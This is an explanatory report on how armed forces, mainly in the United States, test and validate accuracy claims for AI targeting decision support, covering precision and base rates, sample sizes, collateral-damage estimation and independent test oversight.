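# How militaries test and validate accuracy claims for AI targeting decision support

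## What an accuracy figure for a targeting system means

A targeting decision support system is software that detects, classifies, ranks or proposes targets for a person to decide on. It does not release weapons. Armed forces have used such computer aids for decades, for instance to spot aircraft in air defence, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). The older tools follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input. The newer ones use machine learning, in which a model derives its procedure from many examples. The best known is Maven, a US programme of target-detection models that began in 2017. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries whose militaries now also rely on AI in targeting.

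Officials and soldiers have described the accuracy of several of these systems with a single percentage. That figure depends on what the testers counted, which objects they used, and the test conditions, but outsiders seldom learn these details. Governments classify much of the test data, and most of the public evidence concerns the United States and Israel.

### From image to strike

A drone photographs a truck-mounted missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood. A detection model draws a box around each part of the picture that looks like a vehicle. A classification model, often the same one, gives the box a label, "launcher", and a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold set by the developers or users, the system flags the object. Other software may combine the flag with intercepted signals or earlier pictures of the same spot and add the launcher to a list of proposed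 targets, a step called nomination. Analysts vet the entry, a commander approves or rejects it, and, if it is approved, a crew carries out the strike. The last step is the battle damage assessment, an estimate of what the weapon hit and with what effect.

Military doctrines divide targeting into phases differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. They expect decision support systems to be used mostly in the last three, and think their use for setting goals is still more an aspiration than a practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that when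 several such systems feed one decision, an error in one can cascade through the rest. If a classifier mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher, the commander sees a launcher on the target list, with supporting material already attached.

Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It does so whenever its sensors detect something that matches a stored target profile. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. The difference matters for accuracy because an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one will attack it, while the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

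The boundary can shift when a system changes mode. In Blanchard and Bruun's example, the US Patriot air defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Manual mode puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, as an operator watching auto-fire might. Officials often use both phrases loosely, so a listener learns little from "there is a human in the loop" without an explanation of what that human has to do.

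### Counting right and wrong answers

To score a system, a tester needs ground truth, meaning independently established knowledge of what each object was. This is easy to get on a test range, where the tester placed the vehicles. For archived images, ground truth usually means labels attached by human analysts. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the Pentagon's advice to its own test teams, defines it as the labels in the dataset. Those labels can be wrong. If the analysts worked from the same blurred picture as the model, the score measures how often the model agrees with the analysts, and a decoy that fooled both counts as a correct detection. In a war, testers may not learn what an object was until after the strike, if they learn it at all.

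Testers compare the system's output with ground truth and sort each object into one of four groups: targets the system flags, targets it misses, other objects it flags, and other objects it does not flag. The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- Recall is the share of the real targets present that the system flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags.
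- Precision is the share of the things it flags that really are targets.
- Accuracy, in the technical sense, is the share of all its answers that are right.

The base rate is how common real targets are among everything the system examines. It depends on where the system is used, not on the software.

Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are launchers. Its recall is 90%, so it flags 90 launchers and misses 10. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 99 of the 9,900 other objects and correctly passes over 9,801. It therefore classifies 9,891 of the 10,000 objects correctly, an overall accuracy of 98.9%. But only 90 of the 189 objects on the list that reaches the analysts are launchers, a precision of 48%.

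An official could call this system 99%, 90% or 48% accurate and support each figure with a real calculation. The 99% figure is the least informative, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 9,900 objects correctly and score 99.0%, slightly better than the working detector. The Department of Defense makes the same point with a terrorism predictor that always answers that no attack is coming, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

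The low precision comes from the base rate. With precision, recall and the other rates written as fractions, the relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If recall stays at 90% and the false positive rate at 1%, and only the number of launchers changes, the results are these:

| Launchers among 10,000 objects | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
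|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 99.0% |

As launchers become rarer, the detector's accuracy rises slightly while its precision falls sharply. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, which is a convenient way to build an image set, could honestly report a precision of 99%, though the same detector reaches only 48% over this countryside. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 1%, with recall unchanged, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1%, or ten false flags among the 9,900 objects that aren't launchers.

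Raising the threshold can reduce false entries, but it also lowers recall, because some real launchers score low too. Testers sometimes combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 62% here. A detector with the two figures swapped, at 90% precision and 48% recall, would have the same F1 score, but it would send the analysts few false entries and miss more than half of the launchers. The Department of Defense notes that for most real missions, decision makers would have a preference between models with equal F1 scores, and it wants testers to ask troops how they weigh one kind of error against the other.

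These figures describe the software alone. If reviewers reject nine in ten false flags and keep every real one, about 90% of the approved list is launchers. If they approve everything, the share stays at 48%. Where a team falls between those results depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it.

### How many trials a claim needs

A measured percentage is an estimate, and in a short test a system can score better than its true accuracy by luck. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the chance that 100 independent trials all go right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So a tester who stops after 100 trials without an error has only about 63% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

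For 95% confidence, the chance of passing every trial by luck must be no more than 5%. The number of trials, n, must therefore be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), which is 298.07. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide to pass-fail testing, rounds this up to 299 trials without a failure. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a quick approximation. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with laser sensors, derives the same bound and adds that it is necessary but not sufficient, since any error raises the number of trials required. If one error is allowed, the tester in this example needs 473 trials.

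Showing a lower error rate takes more samples. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which deals with age-estimation software, uses 60 samples with no failures to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 5%, 600 for a rate under 0.5%, and 1,500 for 0.2%. Showing that the launcher detector meets the 0.1% false positive rate it would need for 90% precision takes about 3,000 trials with no false positives.

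The trials must also suit the error rate being tested. To show that the system misses fewer than 1% of launchers, the tester needs 299 real launchers. If one object in 100 is a launcher, a random sample needs about 30,000 objects to include that many. To show that fewer than 1% of the system's flags are false, the tester needs ground truth for 299 flagged objects. Getting it on a test range depends on budget, but in a war it requires finding out what each of those objects actually was.

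The trials must also be independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one launcher are closer to a single trial than to 300, because the light, camouflage and background hardly change from frame to frame. *The P-DESTRE* (2020), which presents a set of drone footage of pedestrians, uses an existing rule of thumb to estimate how much its own data can prove. Measuring an error rate to within about a fifth takes 100 divided by the rate, or about 10,000 trials for a rate of 1%. This is a harder task than showing that the rate lies under a ceiling. Errors that are correlated across images raise the number of trials further.

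The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on the choice of test cases. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) define statistical testing as testing on cases drawn at random with the same probabilities they would have in actual use. They regard this as the only kind of testing that directly supports an estimate of reliability. By that standard, 299 error-free trials on sharp daytime pictures of launchers in the open support a claim only about pictures of that kind.

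### Recognition, lawfulness and time

An accuracy figure can be ambiguous even when it comes from a good sample. "95% accurate" might mean that the system recognised the object correctly, that the object or person was a lawful target, or that the information was still true when the weapon arrived. Image tests measure recognition, but people who hear the figure, especially when the subject is a strike, may well think it covers all three.

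International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, allows attacks on objects only if they are military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out what this rule requires of an attacker. The paper does not cover decision support, but the same definition applies whatever tool is used to propose the target.

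Identifying the launcher correctly settles most of the legal question of whether it may be attacked, because it is a military objective by nature, like a tank or a warship, and contributes much the same to the enemy's effort wherever it stands. Identifying a utility truck settles less, because soldiers may be using it, but the ICRC observes that fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of a similar shape. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front is a military objective only while it does so. A detector could therefore label every truck correctly without helping a commander decide which ones he may attack.

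The gap is wider for people, because often nothing visible marks them as targets. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that mark someone as a potential target because data on that person's daily habits correlate with the habits of other suspected targets. Such a system's labels may themselves be suspicions, in which case a high accuracy score means that the software reproduces those suspicions well. Whether a civilian may lawfully be attacked depends on conduct and intent, and acts with different intents can look the same on camera. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who does so to help the other side loses that protection for as long as he takes part in hostilities.

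The ICRC concludes that these legal assessments are qualitative and that nobody can reduce them to formulae or numbers. It does not object to commanders using software to inform the assessments, provided that people make the legal determination. If it is right, testers cannot give a percentage for lawfulness as they can for recognition. They can still measure how often a system's proposals matched the later judgement of lawyers or intelligence officers. That rate of agreement is useful, but an armed force that publishes it as accuracy is claiming more than it measured.

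Both of the other claims can become false as time passes. The launcher may drive away an hour after the drone passes, so a flag that was correct when the image was taken no longer gives its location. A hotel that housed troops last week may house families now and look the same from above. A soldier who surrenders or falls wounded becomes protected within seconds. A test on archived images cannot detect these changes, because it checks the system's answer only against what was true when the image was taken. The tester would have to record the delay between the last observation and the strike, and find out what changed in between.

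Errors at each stage compound. Suppose a system correctly identifies 95% of the targets it proposes, 95% of the correctly identified ones are lawful to strike, and 95% of the lawful ones are still there and still lawful when the weapon lands. About 86% of the strikes then hit something they should have hit, so about one strike in seven is an error.

### Conditions of test and conditions of use

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those it is used in. War reliably produces such differences. The ICRC points out that training data can lose their value soon after a conflict begins, because each side tries to surprise and deceive the other. For example, crews hide missile launchers in barns or build plywood decoys. The Department of Defense uses the term "drift" for the resulting loss of performance, and lists enemy countermeasures, new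 missions and changes in the wider world among its causes.

The headline accuracy figure may barely change when a detector's flags become much less reliable. Suppose the launcher detector is used in a region full of farm machinery, where its false positive rate rises from 1% to 3% and nothing else changes. It now flags 297 other objects along with the 90 launchers. Accuracy falls only from 98.9% to 96.9%, while precision falls by about half, from 48% to 23%.

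*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), by a US National Academies committee that advised the Air Force on testing, states that measurements made on a dataset hold for operations only if the data represent the conditions of deployment. The committee also doubts that any dataset can cover every situation, especially rare events. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on data from the field, which produces a new version that testers must evaluate again. An accuracy figure therefore applies to one version of the software in one set of conditions, and it is hard to use without a version and a date.

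Test organisations distinguish between verification, which establishes whether a system or model meets its specification, and validation, which establishes whether it is accurate enough for its intended use. If a contract requires 90% recall on an agreed set of desert images, a detector that achieves this passes verification. It could still fail validation if that performance isn't good enough for choosing targets in a wooded country with many tractors. The legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a separate assessment of whether a state can use the weapon lawfully.

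A developmental test takes place while engineers are still building the system and checks whether it meets its specifications, often one component at a time. An operational test checks whether ordinary users can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. In the United States, it comes late in the process. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) says that a defence system enters full-rate production and is fielded if it shows in an operational test that it meets its key requirements. For the launcher detector, the developmental result might be a recall and a false positive rate on images the developers held back from training. The operational test would have regular analysts use the detector with live drones, poor weather and an opposing force that hides its launchers, and count how many of the targets they approved were real.

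## How target coordinates and blast estimates are validated

For decades, US forces have used software that measures a target's location, predicts what a particular weapon will do to it, and estimates the harm to civilians nearby. The software takes the target's identity as given. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, which dates from 1968, maintains these tools and the weapons data behind them. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports on the group's work each year. According to DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, the tools had more than 18,000 user accounts in fiscal 2025 and supported over 500 strike packages.

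The tools make a useful baseline for AI because their accuracy claims concern distances, pressures and fragments, which testers can measure.

### Coordinates and their errors

Many guided weapons fly to a set of coordinates. To produce them, an analyst marks the target on imagery in a program called the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which calculates the target's position in three dimensions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyses satellite imagery for the US government, has validated the program for this job. DOT&E's account gives neither the agency's test method nor an error figure. In principle, testers can check the program simply by measuring how far its coordinates for a roof corner or road junction are from the surveyed position.

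The error figures have standard definitions, which appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction on protecting civilians and civilian sites when planning strikes. The software now follows a later version, so some details may have changed. The 2015 text defines three errors, each as a distance at 90% probability:

- Delivery error (CE90) is the radius around the aimpoint within which 90% of munitions should land.
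- Target location error (TLE90) is the radius around the measured coordinates within which the target's true position lies 90% of the time.
- Total error (TE90) combines the two:

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If a bomb has a delivery error of 6 metres and the target coordinates have a location error of 8 metres, the total error is √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. A perfect guidance system would reduce the total only to 8 metres, because the error in the coordinates would remain.

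Location error depends heavily on the source images. The Joint Chiefs rank the sources by accuracy, with a database of stereo images at the top. They warn that coordinates from 5- or 10-metre standard reference imagery are too inaccurate for the automated collateral damage tools.

A distance is meaningless as a measure of accuracy without its probability. Some weapon specifications use the radius that contains half of the impacts instead of 90% of them. If the bomb's misses scatter evenly in all directions and follow a bell curve, its 6-metre radius at 90% is equivalent to about 3.3 metres at 50% or 8.5 metres at 99%. An official could quote any of these figures, but an engineer who knows one of them and the shape of the scatter can calculate the others. An engineer can't do the same kind of conversion with only the launcher detector's recall and precision.

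The claim also takes few drops to test. If 29 independent drops all land inside the circle, testers can be 95% confident that at least 90% of all drops will, by the same arithmetic that gave 299 trials for a 1% error rate. They can often use fewer drops, because they measure how far each one lands from the center as well as whether it lands inside the circle.

### Warheads and live detonations

A second program, the JMEM Weaponeering System, predicts damage. It uses the weapon's characteristics, its delivery accuracy and the target's vulnerability to estimate the aimpoint, the delivery conditions and the number of weapons needed for the effect the commander wants. It also outputs a probability of kill.

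Testers can usually support such a prediction by testing parts of a target instead of repeatedly destroying complete ones. In fiscal 2025 they ran more than 60 experiments on the debris that penetrating rounds throw off behind armour, tracking the fragments optically. They fired fragments into bundles of wiring to learn what it takes to disable the wiring, since the chance of disabling a vehicle depends on the chance of disabling its critical components. They also set off explosives containing aluminium and used the measurements to check and improve models of the later stages of a blast.

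In other tests that year, the group detonated buried munitions in Louisiana and another beneath a two-storey building in Maryland, to study how debris affects people and nearby structures. The programme overall measures the mass, speed and spread of building fragments, along with cratering, ground shock and blast pressure. The models in the weaponeering program and in the collateral damage tool, DCiDE, use the results.

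These tests concern a weakness that the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in 2015, when they wrote that nobody had yet characterised the effects of blast-induced debris, although it had proved a significant hazard to civilians in actual operations. This history is fairly reassuring about the method, because its owners knew what they hadn't measured and could design an experiment to measure it. It also shows that forces may use a tool for years before tests fill such gaps. In fiscal 2025 the programme delivered its first software for estimating brain injuries from large blasts, and planned to verify and validate it the following year.

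This kind of validation works because it measures physical, repeatable effects. Two warheads of the same type, set off in the same way in the same ground, produce similar pressures and fragments, and instruments record the result without anyone interpreting it. How a bomb casing breaks apart also doesn't depend on what the enemy does to protect the target, such as digging a deeper bunker.

The collateral damage tables generally assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs caution that a detonation on flat open ground can have a significantly larger hazard radius than the published one. This is an older form of distribution shift, in which planners know which variable has changed and roughly what effect it has. They usually lack that information when a detection model processes an image of an unfamiliar tractor.

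### Collecting data from real strikes

A test range cannot reproduce everything that happens in a war, so the group also collects records of actual strikes in a searchable database, the Joint Battle Damage Assessment Repository. For US Central Command and Africa Command, the database takes in mission reports, graphics, full-motion video and weaponeering data from the planning stage. DOT&E calls this information perishable, and developers are also working on ways to extract strike details from operational chat logs. DOT&E reported that automated collection brought in more than 90,000 strike products in fiscal 2023.

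The repository's stated purposes include training, analysing how many weapons forces expend, and verifying and validating the weaponeering tools. An analyst can compare the planned and observed results to check whether the bomb landed where it should have and whether the building collapsed as predicted. Video from above is good evidence for both, but much weaker evidence about who was inside, and DOT&E does not describe any use of the repository to compare predicted with actual civilian casualties.

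### From a blast radius to a casualty estimate

Collateral damage estimation uses the coordinate and weapon data. The analyst draws a hazard area around the target, whose radius combines the weapon's total error with the reach of its most dangerous effect. If no civilian object lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise, the analyst moves up to the next of five levels and repeats the estimate with a more specific weapon, fuze or method of attack.

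For the first three levels, the radius is the distance at which a standing, unprotected person in summer uniform has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The fourth level assumes civilians are indoors, and its criterion is less than 1% structural damage from blast. Values in the tables are rounded up as a precaution.

Only the fifth level produces a number of people. For each affected building, the formula is:

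casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. For an indoor site, it depends mainly on whether the inner half of the hazard radius reaches the building or only the outer half does.

A four-storey apartment block beside the target might have 20,000 square feet of floor space, with a quarter of it in the outer half of the radius, so the affected area is 5,000 square feet. If the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 5 × 4 × 0.25, or five casualties. If families from a neighbouring district have taken shelter there and the true density is 20 per 1,000 square feet, the same calculation gives 25 casualties, even though the bomb, the coordinates and the blast model are unchanged.

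Detonations on a test range can improve the estimate of blast radius but not of population density. The rest of the casualty estimate is multiplied by the density, so an error there affects the result even if everything else is measured carefully. The density tables reflect cultural norms for each type of building, by day and by night. They use standard maximum values, which should push the estimates upward. Analysts can replace these values with current intelligence if they have it.

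By design, the method does not cover weapon malfunctions, people walking or driving past unexpectedly, or secondary explosions from stored munitions or fuel. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders not to treat the values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data", and say that nobody should present a fifth-level estimate as a precise casualty count. Commanders still have to act on the estimates, and under the 2015 rules, the defense secretary or the president had to make the decision when an estimate exceeded a casualty limit set for the operation, unless they had delegated that authority.

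### Predicted and actual casualties

The obvious way to test casualty estimates is to compare them with actual casualties over many strikes. A Joint Staff study called for validation with real-world data in 2010. Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA, who co-wrote the study, repeated the call in *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article written with others. *Civilian Casualties* said that the formal process was rigorous but had "never been calibrated with real world data" to test its predictions. It added that such a study might find that the method overestimates casualties in some situations, which would give commanders more freedom of action.

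By January 2021 the Pentagon had released no information on how well DCiDE helps reduce civilian casualties, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Lewis told the publication that "we don't really have an answer" on the tool's effectiveness. He said calibration was lacking because there was no dedicated money for it and no one in the department was responsible for pushing the work forward.

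The law professor Gregory McNeal defended the method in *Guest Post*, a summary of his research on US practice, arguing that commentators on targeted killing had missed the rigorous steps the military follows to avoid civilian casualties. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon also says the process is rigorous and that the department routinely updates it with weapons and strike analysis.

Both sides could be right because they are making different claims. Regular updates from strike data can improve the blast and fragment models even if no one checks whether a strike predicted to cause five casualties caused none or 50. McNeal describes how carefully staff follow the procedure, but a carefully followed procedure can still give biased estimates. The Pentagon could settle the dispute by publishing predicted and observed casualties for a large sample of strikes, including those where it expected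 no civilian harm. That would require reliable counts of the dead and injured, which are much harder to get than crater measurements.

Investigations of single strikes give a partial view. On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft dropped a guided bomb on a building in west Mosul to kill two Islamic State snipers on the second floor. The bomb killed them but also set off explosives that the group had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died, according to the US military's investigation. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The officer who approved the strike did not know about the civilians, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known.

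The case is poor evidence about the accuracy of the formal method, because planners skipped even an informal estimate just before the strike. The snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres, and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there. John Emery, a scholar who has written on these algorithms, called the omission negligent. But a formal estimate might not have prevented the deaths, because it would have excluded secondary explosions and its casualty figure would have relied on the same mistaken belief about who was in the building.

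### Whether the target is what the file says

In Mosul the snipers were there, but the coordinate and blast tools offer even less protection when the target itself is wrong. Suppose an isolated building listed as a weapons store has since become a clinic. The analyst measures its position to within a few metres, and the bomb hits it. The casualty worksheet includes the target building only if planners have classed it as dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. They have not, so the patients are left out of the estimate. With no other buildings inside the radius, the tools work as tested and produce a first-level estimate of "low".

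Planners' safeguards against this depend on records. Before an attack, staff must check the target against the latest no-strike list, a database of protected places such as hospitals, schools and refugee camps. If the imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk, though the strike can still go ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodic reviews of buildings that have lost their protection through military use. If a building shows no sign of returning to its old function after 12 months, commands should have its protected entry removed, leaving only its entry as a military target. Analysts are supposed to keep the removed entry under review. If they don't, and the building becomes a school again, the database will still list it only as a military target.

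Based on feedback from operations, the Joint Chiefs note in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. Their procedure puts identification first and stops the estimate if it is missing. But the collateral damage analyst only confirms that someone else has identified the target, and each combatant command sets its own requirements for how to do so. The instruction lists visual recognition, electronic signals and biometric data among the possible methods, but it doesn't give an error at a stated probability for any of them, although it does for coordinates. Target-detection models such as Maven's supply evidence for identification, so decades of bomb drops and test detonations don't measure how often those models are right.

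## Peacetime test rules and independent testers

In the United States, a new military system normally goes through three rounds of testing before troops receive it in large numbers, and software that helps identify targets is supposed to do the same. The rules are public, but most results for individual AI systems are not. Since 2025 the Pentagon has also cut the staff who check test results independently and shortened the time it allows before fielding some kinds of AI.

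### From the contractor to the field

The launcher detector's developers would test it first. They score the model on images they held back from training and send the results to the government office that manages the programme. The scores help the developers improve the model but are weak evidence for a buyer, because the company chose the images and gains from a good result.

Government testers then run the developmental test, and after that one of the armed services' operational test agencies runs the operational test.

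DOT&E, which also reports on the weaponeering tools, checks the service agencies' work on the most important programmes. A programme can join its oversight list because of its cost, strong interest from Congress or the department, or the critical combat capability it provides. DOT&E approves the test plans for these programmes in advance and later sends Congress and the secretary its own evaluation. Its duties date from laws of the 1980s. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), they are meant to support the fielding of weapons that work in combat "regardless of the competing acquisition priorities".

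In each evaluation, DOT&E first considers whether the testing was adequate. A system is operationally effective if a unit equipped with it can complete its missions in realistic conditions. It is suitable if it is reliable, available and safe enough to use, and its training and manuals are good enough. A launcher detector that finds nearly every launcher but crashes twice a day might be effective yet unsuitable. DOT&E also assesses survivability, which for software mostly means resistance to cyberattack.

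Militaries have traditionally done less testing once a system is in service. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) call this approach "test now, deploy forever" in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary on Pentagon policy. The approach is less suitable for a model that developers retrain every few weeks than for hardware such as a truck.

### Requirements for AI systems

The Pentagon has written separate rules for AI. Its manuals set out what testers must do and its guidebooks explain how, according to a webinar for testers by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for software and cybersecurity. The guidebook of February 2025 covers developmental tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and is more specific about data than the guidebook.

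The manual divides the data into four sets:

- Developers use the training data to build the model.
- They use the validation data to adjust its settings. (This is a different use of the word "validation" from the one above.)
- Developers and testers share the test data, so that both can score the finished model in the same way.
- Testers alone hold the independent test data, which must not contain any item from the other three sets.

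The independent test set has to represent real operations and include faulty inputs and unfamiliar conditions. For the launcher detector, testers might add images of farm machinery, plywood decoys and launchers half hidden in barns. The programme office must also give testers access to the training data so they can check how much it differs from the test set. If the two are nearly identical, a good score is weak evidence of how the model will perform somewhere new.

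Withholding the test data stops a developer from choosing easy cases or tuning the model to the answers, but it does not guarantee that the labels are correct. The department allows synthetic images in the independent test set, which solves this problem because whoever generated an image knows what is in it. Testers then have to show that a model's performance on synthetic images of launchers predicts its performance on images of real ones.

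Each programme's test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the testers will derive others for the mission. The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct answers on a specific dataset. In the earlier example, software that never flags anything scored 99.0% on this measure. Reporting precision and recall as well prevents people from mistaking such a score for good performance, provided that officials include them when they quote the results. The manual leaves the minimum score and number of trials to each programme's own requirements.

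Good technical scores may not predict how well troops do with a system, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. It recommends that testers revise their metrics as they learn more. A new version of the detector might raise recall from 90% to 93% but produce so many extra false flags that analysts review fewer real launchers in an hour.

Operational testers must therefore evaluate the people and the software together. They must measure how often the combination performs its task correctly and how quickly it responds. They also assess whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. The Department of Defense guidebook also lists "calibrated trust" among the things that need testing during development. The term roughly means that users rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. A tester could measure this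 by planting false flags among the real ones and counting how many the analysts reject. For the launcher detector, reviewers who catch nine in ten false flags nearly double the share of real launchers on the approved list.

Under the manual, test plans must state when, how and how often developers train or retrain the model, including during the test itself, and what testers must repeat afterwards. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger new testing after fielding. Testers are to help detect drift in the incoming data and support ways of returning to an earlier version if the current one performs badly. The Department of Defense does not set a fixed interval or standard trigger for retesting, so one programme could order a new operational test whenever precision falls by five points, while another could retest only after users complain.

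The manual also leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers image detectors such as Maven's but not language models that summarise intelligence or rank targets. The guidebook likewise leaves testing generative AI to a later edition. The general rules on operational testing still apply to these language models, but testers have no AI-specific procedure. This gap became a practical problem in 2026, when US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven Smart System to help generate and prioritise targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

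### The test director's results for 2025

DOT&E published 28 evaluations of individual systems in fiscal 2025. It rated the testing in 26 of them, finding it adequate in 16, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. The proportions were similar in the previous nine years. Reasons for the shortfalls included a lack of operational testing before early fielding, differences between the tested and fielded versions, and too little data for rigorous analysis.

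It reached fewer verdicts on the systems themselves:

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

DOT&E rated four of the 11 systems effective, four partially effective and three not effective. The fall from 53% to 36% in the share rated effective may be due to chance. If the true rate were still 53%, four or fewer of 11 systems would be effective about a fifth of the time.

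These figures mostly concern aircraft, ships, munitions and networks, and none of the 28 evaluations covers Maven, so they are not a basis for estimating how often an AI targeting system works. They do show that independent testers regularly find serious problems in systems that have already been through development and testing, which is a reason to be cautious about an accuracy figure that comes only from a developer or programme office.

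In ten of the 28 reports, DOT&E could report only on progress because early fielding and early testing had not produced enough data to judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability. A system may therefore reach troops, and have an official test report, before anyone can tell whether it works.

DOT&E had 173 systems under oversight on 30 September 2025, but it published a list of only 168 names and did not explain the difference. The list includes the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), an Army ground station that turns sensor data into targeting information. DOT&E approved TITAN's test strategy during the year but did not publish an evaluation of the system. The list has no entry named Maven. DOT&E merged some entries and removed some programmes when it reviewed the list in 2025, but the pages that follow it don't show which ones.

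Independent testers may have examined Maven even though it is not on the oversight list. Highly classified programmes can be under oversight, and three of the year's approved test plans appear in public only under titles such as "Classified Test Plan". Maven's models could also be part of a programme with another name. DOT&E sometimes studies unlisted systems too. In fiscal 2025, at the request of Senate appropriators, it delivered two reports on the use of the Joint Fires Network, an unlisted system that shares targeting data between forces. Soldiers have tried out Maven in user-led exercises, and inspectors general have reported on it, but there is no public DOT&E verdict on whether it is effective.

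### Testing a model that keeps changing

The three rounds of testing depend on the system staying much the same from one to the next. A tank's armour does not change between the factory and the proving ground, so testers can combine the results from all three rounds. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a journal paper on Pentagon testing, explains that this fails for machine learning because a model's behaviour changes when its training data change, and random steps in training can produce a different model even from the same data. Testers therefore cannot assume that a new version that fixes one error still does everything else as well as the old one.

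Suppose the launcher detector's developers retrain it every month. The contractor tests the January version, government engineers test the March version, and analysts use the September version in an operational test. If the evaluation appears the following March, it describes software that is six versions old. Freezing the model for a year would solve that problem, but it would not be trained on any decoys the enemy introduced during that year.

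Dividing the work between organisations also makes testing harder. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers have different aims and test in conditions of differing realism, so their results are hard to combine. The government may be unable to obtain training data that the contractor owns, or to share its own secret mission data with the contractor. Problems caused by this split may not appear until the operational test, when they are expensive to fix.

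Repeated testing also makes a pass weaker evidence of accuracy. A detector whose error rate is exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 299 trials without an error. If developers submit 20 such versions and testers use fresh data for each, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To allow for lucky passes, testers have to count the failed versions as well as the successful one. If testers instead reuse one set of images, developers learn a little about the supposedly secret images from every score. Adding new images over time, which the manual suggests but does not require, reduces that risk.

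The 2025 guidebook goes further than the National Academies' 2023 warning about unrepresentative data, stating that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends a "continuum" in which testers join at the design stage, evaluate successive versions and keep learning from the system after it enters service. But the methods and tools for assessing such systems are still emerging, according to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a summary from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E).

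### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

Continuous testing takes more work from testers than a single test at the end. In May 2025, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. In his memorandum, he justified the cut as removing redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require. The cut left nearly four systems on the office's oversight list for each staff member.

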